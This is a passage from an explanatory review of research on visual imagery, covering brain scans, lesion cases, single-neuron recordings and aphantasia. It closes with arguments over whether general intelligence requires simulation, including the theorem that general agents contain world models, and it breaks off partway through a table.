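The timing of brain activity suggests another difference between imagining and seeing. Dijkstra, Mostert and colleagues (2018), in *Differential temporal dynamics during visual imagery and perception*, measured the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, which change as quickly as the activity does. Imagined content became decodable later than seen content. Brain activity during imagery resembled activity during perception about 160 milliseconds after a picture appears, and again from 300 milliseconds on. It did not resemble the earliest stage of perception, so imagery seems to reuse part of the visual process without starting at its beginning.

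### The left fusiform gyrus

Two teams pooled the results of many scanning studies and disagreed about whether visual imagery activates V1. Winlove, Milton and colleagues (2018) concluded in *The neural correlates of visual imagery* that it typically does, even when people have their eyes closed. Spagna and colleagues found no sign of this in 27 experiments, with 380 participants in all, that compared visual imagery with a control task or rest. Activity rose consistently in frontal and parietal areas involved in attention and working memory, and in a small region of the left fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain. They named this region the fusiform imagery node.

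Because a failure to find activity is weak evidence that there was none, they also ran a statistical test of its absence. At each point in the brain, they compared two estimates:

$$\text{BF} = \frac{\text{probability of reported activity at this point}}{\text{average probability across the brain}}$$

They took a ratio below 0.33 as evidence that imagery does not activate a point in the brain. The ratio was below 0.33 throughout early visual cortex, meaning that imagery studies reported activity there less than a third as often as the model predicts for an average point.

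This is good evidence that imagery does not usually raise average activity in early visual cortex much. It is weak evidence about patterns of activity, because Spagna and colleagues left out decoding results. They also left out analyses that looked only at areas chosen in advance. Most of the experiments asked people to imagine complex objects, often from long-term memory, whereas Kosslyn's participants had pictured simple stripes. People may also have formed images during the control tasks, which would hide any activity common to both tasks. To check this, Spagna and colleagues separately analysed ten experiments that used rest as the comparison. They again found no consistent activity in early visual cortex, but ten experiments are few, and people's minds wander when they rest.

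*The Fusiform Imagery Node*, a 2026 perspective by proponents of the region, reports that more powerful scanners have since shown it to be active for imagined objects, colours, words, faces and spatial relationships, so it does not seem to specialise in one kind of content. Its location in the left hemisphere is less certain. *Visual imagery of familiar people and places in category selective cortex* (2025) found little difference between the two hemispheres, although it mostly compared one kind of imagery with another instead of with rest.

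### Imagery after brain damage

In 1978, Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti reported on two patients in Milan with right-hemisphere damage who ignored things to their left. The researchers asked the patients to imagine standing in the cathedral square, facing the cathedral, and to describe what was around them. The patients named mainly buildings on their right. When they then imagined looking the other way from the cathedral steps, they named buildings they had previously left out and omitted ones they had just described.

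The patients clearly remembered both sides of the square, so the problem arose when they used that knowledge to imagine it from a particular viewpoint. Kosslyn's theory naturally explains this as losing the left side of the buffer or being unable to inspect it. But this type of neglect usually follows damage to frontal and parietal areas, far beyond early visual cortex. Spagna and colleagues think that the brain may still build the whole image, and that the patients fail to explore or maintain its left side. The case is strong evidence that people organise an imagined scene by left and right. It doesn't establish a depictive format, because someone who mentally listed the buildings on the left and those on the right could also lose one of the lists.

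Damage to early visual cortex often does not take away imagery. Spagna and colleagues cite patients who still reported vivid images after damage restricted to the occipital lobe, which contains early visual cortex. Some had such extensive damage on both sides that they were blind. These cases are the best evidence against a strong version of the buffer theory, in which people need early visual cortex to form images, because they test that need directly. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which early visual cortex adds detail to images that other areas can form without it. Patients may not notice that this detail is gone, and a few surviving cells might still support some of it.

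Damage further forward can have the opposite effect. *The Architect Who Lost the Ability to Imagine* (Thorudottir et al., 2020) describes a man who could easily visualise buildings until a stroke affected both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could picture almost nothing and depended on design software to see what he was working on. The researchers compared him with four other people who had had strokes in the same arteries but could still form images. He scored similarly on tests of perception, but only he had damage to the right lingual gyrus and part of the left fusiform gyrus, close to where Spagna and colleagues found activity. The fusiform damage is the more likely cause, because an earlier patient had kept his imagery after losing the lingual gyrus on both sides. That patient also had some damage to the left fusiform gyrus, however, so the exact location within it must matter.

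*Lesions Causing Aphantasia are Connected to the Fusiform Imagery Node* (2026) covers 12 people who lost their imagery after brain damage. The damage reached the node in only five of them, but in all 12 it affected places functionally connected to the node, meaning that their activity normally rises and falls with the node's. This suggests that imagery depends on a network in which the node is important. It is weaker evidence that people need the node itself, because seven lost their imagery with the node intact.

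Imagining and seeing must depend on at least partly different tissue, even if they also have much in common, because some people have lost most of their sight and kept their imagery, and the architect lost his imagery but could still see. These cases make it hard to argue that imagining is simply seeing in reverse.

### Single neurons that respond to imagined objects

A scan combines the activity of a huge number of neurons, so two overlapping patterns might come from different neurons that are close together. Recordings from single neurons can rule this out, but they require electrodes inside the brain. Most of these recordings come from people with severe epilepsy, whose doctors implant electrodes to find the source of their seizures.

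In 2000, Gabriel Kreiman and colleagues published recordings of this kind from neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. Koenig-Robert and colleagues report that 88% of the neurons responded most strongly to the same thing, such as a particular face, whether people saw it or imagined it. However, later researchers found that some neurons in this region also responded to the written name of the person or object that they responded to most strongly. These neurons may therefore represent who or what someone is thinking of, whether or not that person forms a mental image.

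Wadia and colleagues (2026), in *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*, recorded from the ventral temporal cortex, a visual area that includes the fusiform gyrus. They first worked out how its neurons represent objects that people see. An artificial neural network for recognising images reduced each picture to 50 numbers, which describe its visual features. About 80% of the neurons that responded to pictures fitted a simple rule,

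$$r = \mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

where $r$ is how fast the neuron fires, $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of 50 numbers for the picture, $\mathbf{a}$ is the combination of features that the neuron prefers, and $b$ is a constant. One neuron might fire faster the rounder and smoother an object looks, for example, and another the more it looks like an animal. With enough neurons, the researchers could run the rule backwards, estimate $\mathbf{x}$ from the firing rates, and reconstruct the picture.

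They then asked people to imagine some of the same objects. Of 107 neurons that fitted the rule, 43 (40%) became active again, and their firing reflected the same preferred features. The match was close enough to reconstruct what people were imagining, which Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026) describes as a first for this type of study. In *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) add that the visual features explained the activity better than the objects' meanings did. They think 40% probably underestimates the overlap because the measurements are noisy.

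This is the most direct evidence so far that people imagine objects using some of the same neurons and the same code that they use to see them. It favours a perception-like format over a language-like one, but it does not establish a depictive format in Kosslyn's sense. A value for roundness doesn't correspond to any part of the object, and the distance between two neurons need not correspond to a distance in the picture. The code is closer to a list of measurements than to a drawing or a sentence. The recordings also can't establish that people need these neurons to imagine.

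### Telling the imagined from the seen

If people imagine and see with the same neurons, they might sometimes confuse the two. In 1910, Cheves Perky asked people to imagine objects such as a banana while she secretly projected faint pictures of those objects onto a screen. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people did not notice the projections, presumably because they mistook them for their own mental images.

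Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming have proposed an explanation for such mistakes. The brain adds up the signals from imagining and seeing, and treats the result as real if it is strong enough:

$$s_{\text{imagined}} + s_{\text{seen}} > \theta$$

Here $\theta$ is a threshold. If it is 0.7, an image with a strength of 0.5 will seem imaginary on its own, but adding a faint real pattern with a strength of 0.3 will make it seem real. Perky's participants would then have been below the threshold even with both signals combined. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023) reported that the vividness of images and the visibility of real patterns correlated with activity in the same frontal areas and in the anterior insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain. A program trained to recognise strong signals in one case could recognise them in the other with only 52%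 to 53% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

*A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (Dijkstra et al., 2025) traced the combined signal to the fusiform gyrus on both sides of the brain. Changes in activity there predicted when people would confuse a mental image with something real. Dijkstra's team links setting the threshold to the anterior insula, and she told Scientific American that a problem with this process may cause hallucinations in schizophrenia. These findings are correlations, and the brain may have clues other than signal strength. Wadia and colleagues could tell imagined objects from seen ones using the activity of only a small number of neurons, though it is unclear which difference in that activity made this possible.

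Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, treat confusing imagination with reality as a potential drawback of being able to simulate. Someone who imagines a car coming should think about what to do, but shouldn't jump out of the way.

### Areas that respond to physical events

Fischer, Mikhael and colleagues (2016), in *Functional neuroanatomy of intuitive physical inference*, looked for the brain areas that people use to predict physical events. They showed people videos of unstable block towers and asked either where the blocks would fall or whether more of them were blue or yellow. Both questions used the same videos and were about equally hard, so extra activity for the first question probably had to do with physics. This extra activity appeared in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes that people also use to plan movements and handle tools.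 Researchers now call these areas the physics network.

Later studies used scans to test what information the network carries. In *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, Schwettmann and colleagues (2019) could decode how heavy an object was, even when they trained their program on one kind of event and tested it on another. In *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain*, Pramod, Cohen and colleagues (2022) found the same for whether a scene was stable, but not in the visual areas that people use to recognise objects. It is hard to explain a pattern shared across such different scenes by how they look. This suggests that the network represents physical properties. A simulation would need these as input, but so would a person who judged stability by a general rule.

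In 2025, R. T. Pramod and colleagues reported that the network also carries information about whether objects are about to touch, which is evidence of prediction. Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, followed this up with electrodes in the superior parietal lobule, near the top of the brain. Their main participant was a man with paralysis who had received the implants for a brain-computer interface trial. He watched 48 short videos in which a cylinder rolled towards a bowl or a cube flew towards a mug, and either hit it or missed.

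The neurons' activity already differed between hits and misses about 400 milliseconds before contact. A program trained on the rolling cylinder could predict the outcome for the flying cube before contact, and vice versa, so the neurons were not just responding to the look of one kind of scene. The prediction carried over only for neurons that had also been more active for physical events in two other tasks, including Fischer's tower task. As a group, these neurons also carried information about which of two hand movements the man intended to make, though neurons that were not more active for physical events were about as likely to be tuned to the movement.

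This is strong evidence that the brain anticipates physical outcomes in a form that applies to more than one situation, but the anticipation may not come from simulation. The man might have learned to associate certain paths with a hit, and because he saw every video twice in each session, he might have remembered how some ended. To show that he was simulating, the researchers would have to find activity that represented the cylinder's intermediate positions in order. Bougou and colleagues list this kind of step-by-step updating as an open question. They also acknowledge that the single-neuron results come from one person and one small patch of cortex.

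Evidence that people need these areas for physical reasoning comes mainly from brain damage. *Precise functional connections between the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and areas recruited for physical inference* cites patients with injuries to parts of the network who had trouble with mechanical reasoning. These patients often also had apraxia, a difficulty in carrying out skilled movements, so it is hard to tell whether they had lost the ability to predict events or to plan actions. *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines* (Pramod and Kanwisher, 2026) still lists as an open question whether the network is necessary for physical reasoning. It is also unclear how far the network overlaps with neighbouring areas that become active during almost any difficult task, though Pramod's evidence suggests that the two are at least partly separate.

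The physics network largely lies outside the fusiform gyrus and early visual cortex. This fits the split between physics and appearance that Balaban and Ullman propose in *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition*, and makes it plausible that a person could predict a collision without picturing it. But people may often do both. *Inferring occluded projectile motion changes connectivity within a visuo-fronto-parietal network* describes earlier scans of people working out physical events they could not see. Activity in early visual areas resembled the activity that seeing those events would produce, as if people were also picturing them. The scans can't show whether the picture helps with the prediction or only accompanies it.

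## People without mental imagery

Some people report that they never see anything in the mind's eye. If a task requires a conscious image, they should fail at it or need another way to do it. Studying them can therefore test whether thinking depends on images, which brain scans alone can't do.

### How researchers identified aphantasia

In 1880, Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table as it had looked that morning and describe the image's brightness, sharpness and colours. Most of the scientists he first approached protested that they knew of no such images. This amazed Galton because they could describe what they had seen in lifelike detail, and he thought such people could even become accomplished painters. The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Aphantasia reimagined* (2025), calls this the puzzle of aphantasia, in which people who deny having images do well at tasks that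 seem to require them.

Few researchers pursued the puzzle until the neurologist Adam Zeman met a patient known as MX, who had suddenly lost his imagery after minor surgery. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes the case. MX could no longer imagine the faces of his wife and close friends, yet he did well on tests of language, memory and intelligence. He differed only in mental rotation. Ten people of similar age and occupation took longer to respond as the angle between two objects grew, as people usually do. MX's response times rose as the angle increased to 40°, then stayed almost flat up to 160°. He was as accurate as the others, and said he compared the angles of the objects by eye.

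After Zeman's team published the case in 2010, people contacted them to say they had never been able to visualise. In 2015, Zeman and his colleagues described 21 of these people and introduced the term "aphantasia", from the Greek *phantasia*, an appearance or image. Most of the 21 still had some involuntary images, for example in dreams, so definitions usually specify voluntary imagery.

### The vividness questionnaire

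Nearly all research since then has relied on the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, which David Marks published in 1973. It asks people to picture four scenes, such as a rising sun, and to rate four details of each from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision). Total scores run from 16, which means no image for any detail, to 80.

Researchers disagree about the highest score that counts as aphantasia. Phillips lists cutoffs of 23, 25, 30 and 32. A person can score 32 by reporting moderately clear images of half the details and no image of the rest (8 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 32). Estimates of how common aphantasia is depend heavily on the cutoff. *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities* covered 9,063 people, of whom 0.9% scored 16 and another 3.3% scored between 17 and 32. *Diversity of aphantasia revealed by multiple assessments of visual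 imagery* covered 2,871 people in Japan, of whom a similar 3.6% scored between 17 and 32, but only two people, or 0.07%, scored 16. Around 4% of people thus have very weak imagery or none, but estimates of how many have none at all differ more than tenfold.

The questionnaire also has the weakness of all self-report. Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026) point out in *The diversity of consciousness* that two people with equally good images may honestly rate them differently, since neither can see the other's. People may also not count images that are very faint or brief. When Zeman and colleagues asked people who had scored 16 whether they ever had brief flashes of imagery, 30% said yes.

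However, aphantasia is unlikely to be just an unusual way of describing ordinary images. Phillips, who considers himself aphantasic, reports that he can imagine sounds reasonably vividly, so he can compare the two senses and notice that his visual imagery is missing. Many people with aphantasia can't make this comparison because their imagery is weak or absent in several senses. Estimates of the proportion of people with aphantasia who lack only visual imagery range from about 10% to 30%.

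### Tests that don't rely on ratings

Three tests measure effects that a mental image should have on something else. The most widely used is binocular rivalry. An experimenter shows green horizontal stripes to one eye and red vertical stripes to the other, and people see one pattern at a time rather than a blend. Most people are more likely to see green first if they have just imagined the green stripes. Keogh and Pearson (2018) found no such effect in people with aphantasia. In a later study by the same researchers, 88% of people who scored below 32 on the questionnaire showed no effect. The test is better at detecting whether somebody has imagery than at measuring how vivid it is. Monzel and colleagues report that among people with ordinary imagery, its results don't track differences in vividness between individuals.

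Pupil size is another measure of imagery, because most people's pupils shrink when they imagine something bright. Kay and colleagues (2022) found that this did not happen in people with aphantasia. These participants' pupils did widen when the task involved more items, which is a normal sign of effort and suggests that they had not given up on the task.

Wicken and colleagues (2021) measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, while participants read frightening stories. It rose as the story went on in most readers but stayed almost flat in people with aphantasia, although frightening pictures affected them as much as anyone else. The researchers excluded trials in which people could not summarise the story, so inattention doesn't explain the result. This is less direct evidence about images than the other two tests provide, because a story might frighten someone less for other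 reasons. But the three results together are hard to explain if people with aphantasia have ordinary images and just describe them oddly.

### What people with aphantasia can do

Pounder and colleagues (2022) gave people with and without aphantasia several tasks that psychologists had assumed required imagery. In one, people watched boxes change colour in sequence and then tapped them in the same order. In another, they worked out in their heads how many moves it would take to rearrange three coloured balls into a target pattern. The third was mental rotation. Phillips reports that the groups did about equally well on all three. People with aphantasia were somewhat slower on the harder ball problems, and those who scored 16 were slower at rotation.

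Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024) also found that people with aphantasia were slower at mental rotation but more accurate. They more often said they used logic and rules, while others more often imagined turning the object or themselves. The slower responses might therefore reflect a careful method rather than a poor one.

Visual working memory, the ability to remember what one has just seen for a few seconds, also seems largely intact. Knight and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent people from putting what they saw into words. They showed a striped patch for a quarter of a second, covered it with another pattern, and asked for the angle of the stripes nine seconds later. On half of the trials, people also had to memorise a sequence of dots during the delay. People who scored 16 on the questionnaire did no worse than others. Monzel and colleagues mention other studies that found small deficits,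 and one person with aphantasia fell behind only when a memory task became very difficult.

Bainbridge and colleagues (2021) asked people to draw photographs of rooms from memory. People with aphantasia drew fewer objects, and in less detail, than people with imagery, but they drew them in the right places and at the right size. The two groups drew equally well when they could see the photograph, so drawing skill didn't explain the difference. People with aphantasia also added fewer objects that had not been in the room.

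### What differs

The clearest differences are in how people recall their own lives. People with aphantasia give fewer details when they describe past events or imagine future ones. *Missing images* reports that they give fewer details about times, places and emotions as well as how things looked, which suggests that the deficit is not only visual. The review also reports less activity in the hippocampus, which helps people remember events. In eyewitness tests, people with aphantasia recalled about 30% less of what they had seen, but *Real-world implications of aphantasia* found that what they did recall was no less accurate.

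Phillips warns that people without mental imagery may remember just as much as others but report it more cautiously. The drawings in Bainbridge's study contained few invented objects, which supports him, because a cautious person leaves out guesses, both right and wrong. Tests that make people choose between answers would avoid this problem, but several that researchers have tried were so easy that almost everyone got nearly full marks.

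Monzel and Reuter (2024) found that people with aphantasia took longer than others to find objects hidden in crowded scenes, as in *Where's Wally?*, and caution is a poorer explanation for this result. Picturing an object may help people to spot it. Some people with aphantasia are also worse at recognising faces, but only in poor conditions, such as when the picture is noisy. Monzel and colleagues suggest that people with aphantasia can usually compensate by other means, and fall behind only when a task is too hard for those means to work.

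Lacking mental imagery may sometimes help. Monzel and colleagues cite evidence that people with aphantasia may be less distracted by irrelevant sensory detail when solving complex reasoning problems.

### Three explanations and their predictions

There are three main explanations of how people manage imagery tasks without reporting images. They may have images that remain unconscious. They may have lost imagery of how objects look but kept imagery of where things are and how they are arranged. Or they may use words, rules and general knowledge instead. These explanations make different predictions:

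| | Unconscious images | Spatial imagery kept | Words and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry and pupil tests | Probably normal | No effect of imagined colour or brightness | No effect |
| Mental rotation | Slower for larger angles | Slower for larger angles | Angle need not matter |
| Tasks about appearance | Normal | Harder than tasks about layout | Harder when words don't help |

The results in the first row of the table count against the idea that people with aphantasia have unconscious images. Defenders of the idea reply that an image might have to be conscious to affect binocular rivalry, or that people with aphantasia don't bother to form images unless the task requires them. The pupil results make a lack of effort unlikely, and most people picture a frightening story as they read it without needing an incentive.

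Phillips prefers the idea that people with aphantasia keep spatial imagery. Brain damage can impair visual imagery while sparing spatial imagery. In 1988, Martha Farah and colleagues described a patient who was normal at mental rotation and map scanning but did badly when he had to imagine colours or animals' tails. A person with only spatial imagery might honestly choose "no image at all" on the vividness questionnaire, since sensing layout without colour or brightness is nothing like seeing. In *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, Phillips adds that people with aphantasia score as high as others on questionnaires specifically about spatial imagery.

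This explanation also fits the drawings, in which the layout was right but objects were missing. In another experiment, Liu and Bartolomeo asked people to imagine pairs of things and compare them, for example to say whether a beaver or a fox is longer. People with aphantasia were as accurate as others but slower, except on questions about spatial layout. The explanation is less convincing for the rivalry test. Phillips attributes that result to an inability to imagine colour, but the two patterns also differ in the direction of their stripes, which someone with good spatial imagery should be able to imagine.

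*Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition* applies Balaban and Ullman's split between physics and appearance to aphantasia. On this account, the part of the mind that works out how objects move would be intact, but the part that forms images of them would not. In Monzel and colleagues' explanation, the intact part also includes facts about objects, such as their material and colour, so people with aphantasia could use it to answer some questions about appearance without an image.

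There is good evidence that people without mental imagery use words and rules for at least some tasks. Most people remember vertical and horizontal stripes better than slanted ones, but Keogh and colleagues (2021) did not find this advantage in people with aphantasia, who may have remembered a label such as "two o'clock". MX did worse on a spatial memory task when he had to keep saying "the" aloud, but not when he had to tap out a pattern with his hand, which is the opposite of what happens with most people.

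Yet words do not explain Knight's memory results well, and even MX sometimes used imagery. When Zhao and colleagues (2022) had him rotate letters, his response times followed the usual pattern, and his brain produced an electrical signal that normally accompanies mental rotation. He apparently turned the letters in his mind but compared angles for drawings of objects. If one man used different methods for two similar tasks, a single explanation is unlikely to cover everyone with a low score on the questionnaire.

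### Decoding imagined content in aphantasia

*Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest apparent evidence for unconscious images. The researchers scanned people who were looking at coloured, striped patches or trying to imagine them. The people with aphantasia had low questionnaire scores and had also taken the rivalry test. From activity in V1, a program could identify which patch someone was trying to imagine equally well in people with and without aphantasia.

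The patterns differed from those for seeing, however. The researchers also trained a program on brain activity from seeing and tested it on activity from imagining. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity, reports that the program was correct 43.9% of the time for people with ordinary imagery but 26.2% of the time for people with aphantasia, which was not reliably better than guessing. In people with aphantasia, the activity was also on the same side of the brain as the patch they were trying to imagine, whereas the visual cortex normally represents things on the opposite side.

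The study's title calls this "imageless imagery", and UNSW's announcement, *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), describes images that remain unconscious. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) reply in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* that activity should not count as imagery unless it resembles perception. The philosopher Andrea Blomkvist explains why the disagreement is more than verbal. Unconscious images are supposed to explain how people remember a pattern or mentally rotate a shape, and they could do this because they have the same content and format as something seen. If the activity in V1 differs from perception in either, it lacks what was meant to make it useful.

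Her objection is persuasive, but the activity might still help in some other way. The decoded information doesn't have to be visual, because Vetter and colleagues (2014) used activity in blindfolded people's early visual cortex to decode what kind of sound they were hearing.

Other brain-scanning studies have given inconsistent results. *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery* reports that when people with aphantasia listened to evocative sounds, such as a flock of seagulls, a program could identify the sound from activity in V1, but not when they tried to picture its source. This conflicts with Chang's finding that deliberate attempts at imagery leave decodable activity, though the reason may be that Chang's participants tried to picture striped patches rather than things like seagulls. *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations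 in mental imagery of aphantasics* (Horikawa, 2025), a conference abstract, reports that imagery in people with aphantasia shares visual features with perception, which the case for unconscious images requires.

*Working memory signals in early visual cortex* comes closer to showing that people use such activity. Participants remembered a pattern for a few seconds, and the researchers could reconstruct it from early visual cortex equally well in strong and weak imagers. The quality of the information there also correlated with how precisely people remembered the pattern, even in those with no imagery. But these people had just seen the pattern, and holding on to a recent sight may be easier than creating an image from nothing.

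People with and without imagery may differ partly in how their brain areas work together. *Seeing Without Seeing* cites a study that used a powerful scanner and found weaker connections in aphantasia between the fusiform gyrus and frontal and parietal areas. Spagna and colleagues located their imagery node in the fusiform gyrus. With weaker connections, information about an object could be present in visual areas without becoming a conscious image.

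### Thinking without conscious pictures

People with aphantasia can rotate shapes, plan a sequence of moves and remember what they have just seen. These abilities therefore do not require conscious pictures, so human thinking cannot consist entirely of such pictures. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), which tests language models on imagery tasks, argues that the verbal strategies people report give renewed support to the idea that such thinking can be purely propositional.

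Conscious images may still be useful to the people who have them. The differences in visual search and autobiographical memory suggest that images make some tasks easier. Comparisons between groups can't prove this, because people with aphantasia may differ from others in more than their imagery. Many studies also recruit them through online communities devoted to aphantasia, whose members may be unusually interested in how they think.

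People with aphantasia may still simulate. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (Speed, Geraerds and McRae, 2025) tested whether they reactivate perceptual information when they understand words, which is simulation in the broad sense. Thirty people with aphantasia and 29 without decided whether one word named a part of another, as horns are part of a bull. When the pairs that called for a "no" were unrelated, such as "apple" and "cloud", people could say yes to any words that went together. When those pairs were also related, such as "banana" and "chimpanzee", this no longer worked, and people presumably had to think about what the object was like.

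Both groups slowed down by a similar amount when the shortcut failed. Both also responded faster to parts that other people had said were in their first image of the object. This suggests that people with aphantasia draw on perceptual information without a conscious image. However, the perceptual ratings explained less than 1% of the variation in response times in either group, and they may have predicted response times only because they were correlated with some unmeasured property of the words. A larger study, *Simulation in the 'Blind' mind*, tested 104 people with aphantasia and 104 without. Both groups responded faster to words associated with more sensory and bodily experience.

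Simulation of movement may be different. In *Explicit and implicit motor simulations are impaired in individuals with aphantasia*, Dupont and colleagues (2024) measured activity in the motor system while people imagined a movement or watched somebody else make one. People with aphantasia lacked the usual response in both cases, so their difficulty extended beyond images they tried to form. These participants had reported that they could not mentally simulate movements either, so people who lack only visual images might respond normally.

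The ball problems in Pounder's study are a closer test of mental simulation than understanding the word "horns", which doesn't require imagining how a situation changes over time. In the ball problems, each imagined move changes what can happen next. People with aphantasia solved them about as accurately as others, which fits Hamrick's suggestion that they can run simulations without experiencing images. But they might instead have used rules to work out the moves. Problems about block towers and bouncing balls would be a better test, because people who simulate them should make characteristic errors and take longer when the imagined event lasts longer.

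## Arguments of principle for and against simulation as the basis of general intelligence

People simulate some physical events, use rules for others, and can do much of both without conscious mental images. A machine might need simulation more than people do, or not at all. Researchers have therefore also asked what any system would need to cope with unfamiliar problems.

### The case for simulation

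Someone who has memorised how a hundred stacks of plates behaved may be unable to predict what a stack with a book in the middle will do, but someone who can simulate the stack only has to know how books and plates behave. Brenden Lake and colleagues relied on this kind of flexibility in their 2017 proposal for machines that learn and think like people. They argued that such machines should build causal models of the world, grounded in an intuitive understanding of physics and of other minds, so that they could learn new tasks from few examples.

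Simulation also lets an agent discover mistakes before it acts. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that an agent that can only react to outcomes has to carry out a course of action before it can learn about it. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, gives the example of taking a bend too fast. A self-driving system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of trials to find out that the car will skid, while an adolescent who learns to drive in about 20 hours can predict the skid from general knowledge of how things move. This argument is weaker where the danger is rare. Ordinary driving includes few skids, so a model learned from it may be least reliable where a real trial would do the most harm.

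Finally, one model can serve many goals. Knowing how plates slide helps a robot stack, wash or carry them, whereas a robot that has learned only which movements stack plates must start again for each new task. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Meta, suggests that people and animals have a single world-model engine, probably in the prefrontal cortex, which they configure for the task at hand. Sharing it across tasks might also explain how people reason by analogy. In the machine he proposes, one module suggests a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the results, and another module scores them. The machine then carries out the start of the best sequence. His position paper argues for building such a system but does not test one.

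An older argument, unlike these, appeals to mental images. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) that intelligence in the fully human sense requires "reasoning backward from a mental image of the desired outcome" to an image of the actions that would bring it about. He thought early AI researchers had been wrong to assume that sensory systems were irrelevant to thinking. He noted that their attempts to build intelligence without senses had failed, but admitted that the same reasoning would show that intelligence requires two legs, which those systems also lacked. He also acknowledged that human thought may use the visual system largely because evolution had already built one, a constraint that engineers need not share. The success of programs trained mainly on text has since weakened his argument from those early failures.

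### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from sensing and acting without any internal representation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set a limit on this idea in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, in the sense that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices alone.

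The theorem assumes the following:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always tell which one it is in.
- The next state depends only on the current state and the action, with probabilities that never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is its depth.
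- For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The number $\delta$ is its failure rate.
- The agent always makes the same choice when it has the same history and goal.

Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and $\hat{P}$ the estimate extracted from the agent. Then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

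Suppose a grip on a plate works 70% of the time. If the agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 50, its estimate of that rate will be within about 0.10 of the true value. At depth 500, it will be within about 0.03. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success at depth 500 must contain an estimate within 0.09.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a researcher asks a robot to grip the plate ten times, and the robot's first move commits it to one of two goals, that the grip works at most $r$ times or that it works more than $r$ times. When $r$ is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so a perfect agent will choose it. When $r$ is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so the agent will switch. From the switch, the researcher can infer that the grip works between about 65% and 74% of the time. More trials would narrow this range, but an imperfect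 agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which widens it.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. They trained the agents on sequences of random actions in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. They could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

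The theorem has two gaps that matter for general intelligence. First, it doesn't require an agent to know much about rare events. If an action has a 1% chance of breaking the plate, the error bound for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 50 is about 2 percentage points, so the estimate extracted from the agent could be zero. Second, another theorem in the same paper shows that the behavior of an agent that pursues only immediate results may reveal nothing about the probabilities, however good the agent is, so the need for a model comes from planning over several steps.

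In the later paper *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) change the assumptions by considering imperfect agents that always make the same choice given the same state and goal. They prove that no such agent can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit on every goal as goals become deeper. They therefore ask which parts of an agent's model must be accurate if it does well on the goals that test those parts. An agent shopping online must know what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but it can succeed with a completely wrong model of pages it never uses.

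*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole state, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states. The agent can meet these goals by wandering at random after its first choice, and may achieve one without knowing it. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent need not know the underlying world at all.

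How much an outsider can learn about an agent's predictions also depends on the task. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) considers agents that bet on what they will observe. An agent that bets well must have a memory that distinguishes between pasts that lead to different futures. But an agent offered even odds that a tower will fall makes the same bet whether it thinks the chance is 60% or 90%, so the bet does not reveal its full prediction. Bets at a range of different odds can reveal it.

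Richens and colleagues conclude that developers cannot avoid the problem of modelling the world and should consider building explicit models. But their theorem also supports training an agent for broad competence without building in a model, since the agent would have to learn one along the way. The choice then depends on which method learns faster or fails less often, which the theorem does not address.

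### Having, running and rendering a model

The theorem concerns what information an agent's choices contain. Richens and colleagues state that it does not show how the agent uses its model, for example whether the agent plans with it. An agent could consist of an enormous table that lists an action for every possible history and goal. If the actions were good enough, a researcher could extract the environment's probabilities from the table, even though the agent only looks up its next action and never predicts anything.

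The theorem is equally silent about pictures. Its states could be numbered 1 to 20, as they might be in the random environment, where there is nothing to see. The extracted model says only how likely state 7 is to follow state 3 after a given action. Three abilities that people often call "having a world model" therefore need separating:

| Ability | What it involves | A robot moving plates |
|---|---|---|
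| Having a model | The system contains the information needed to predict what follows an action | Its choices reveal how often each grip works |
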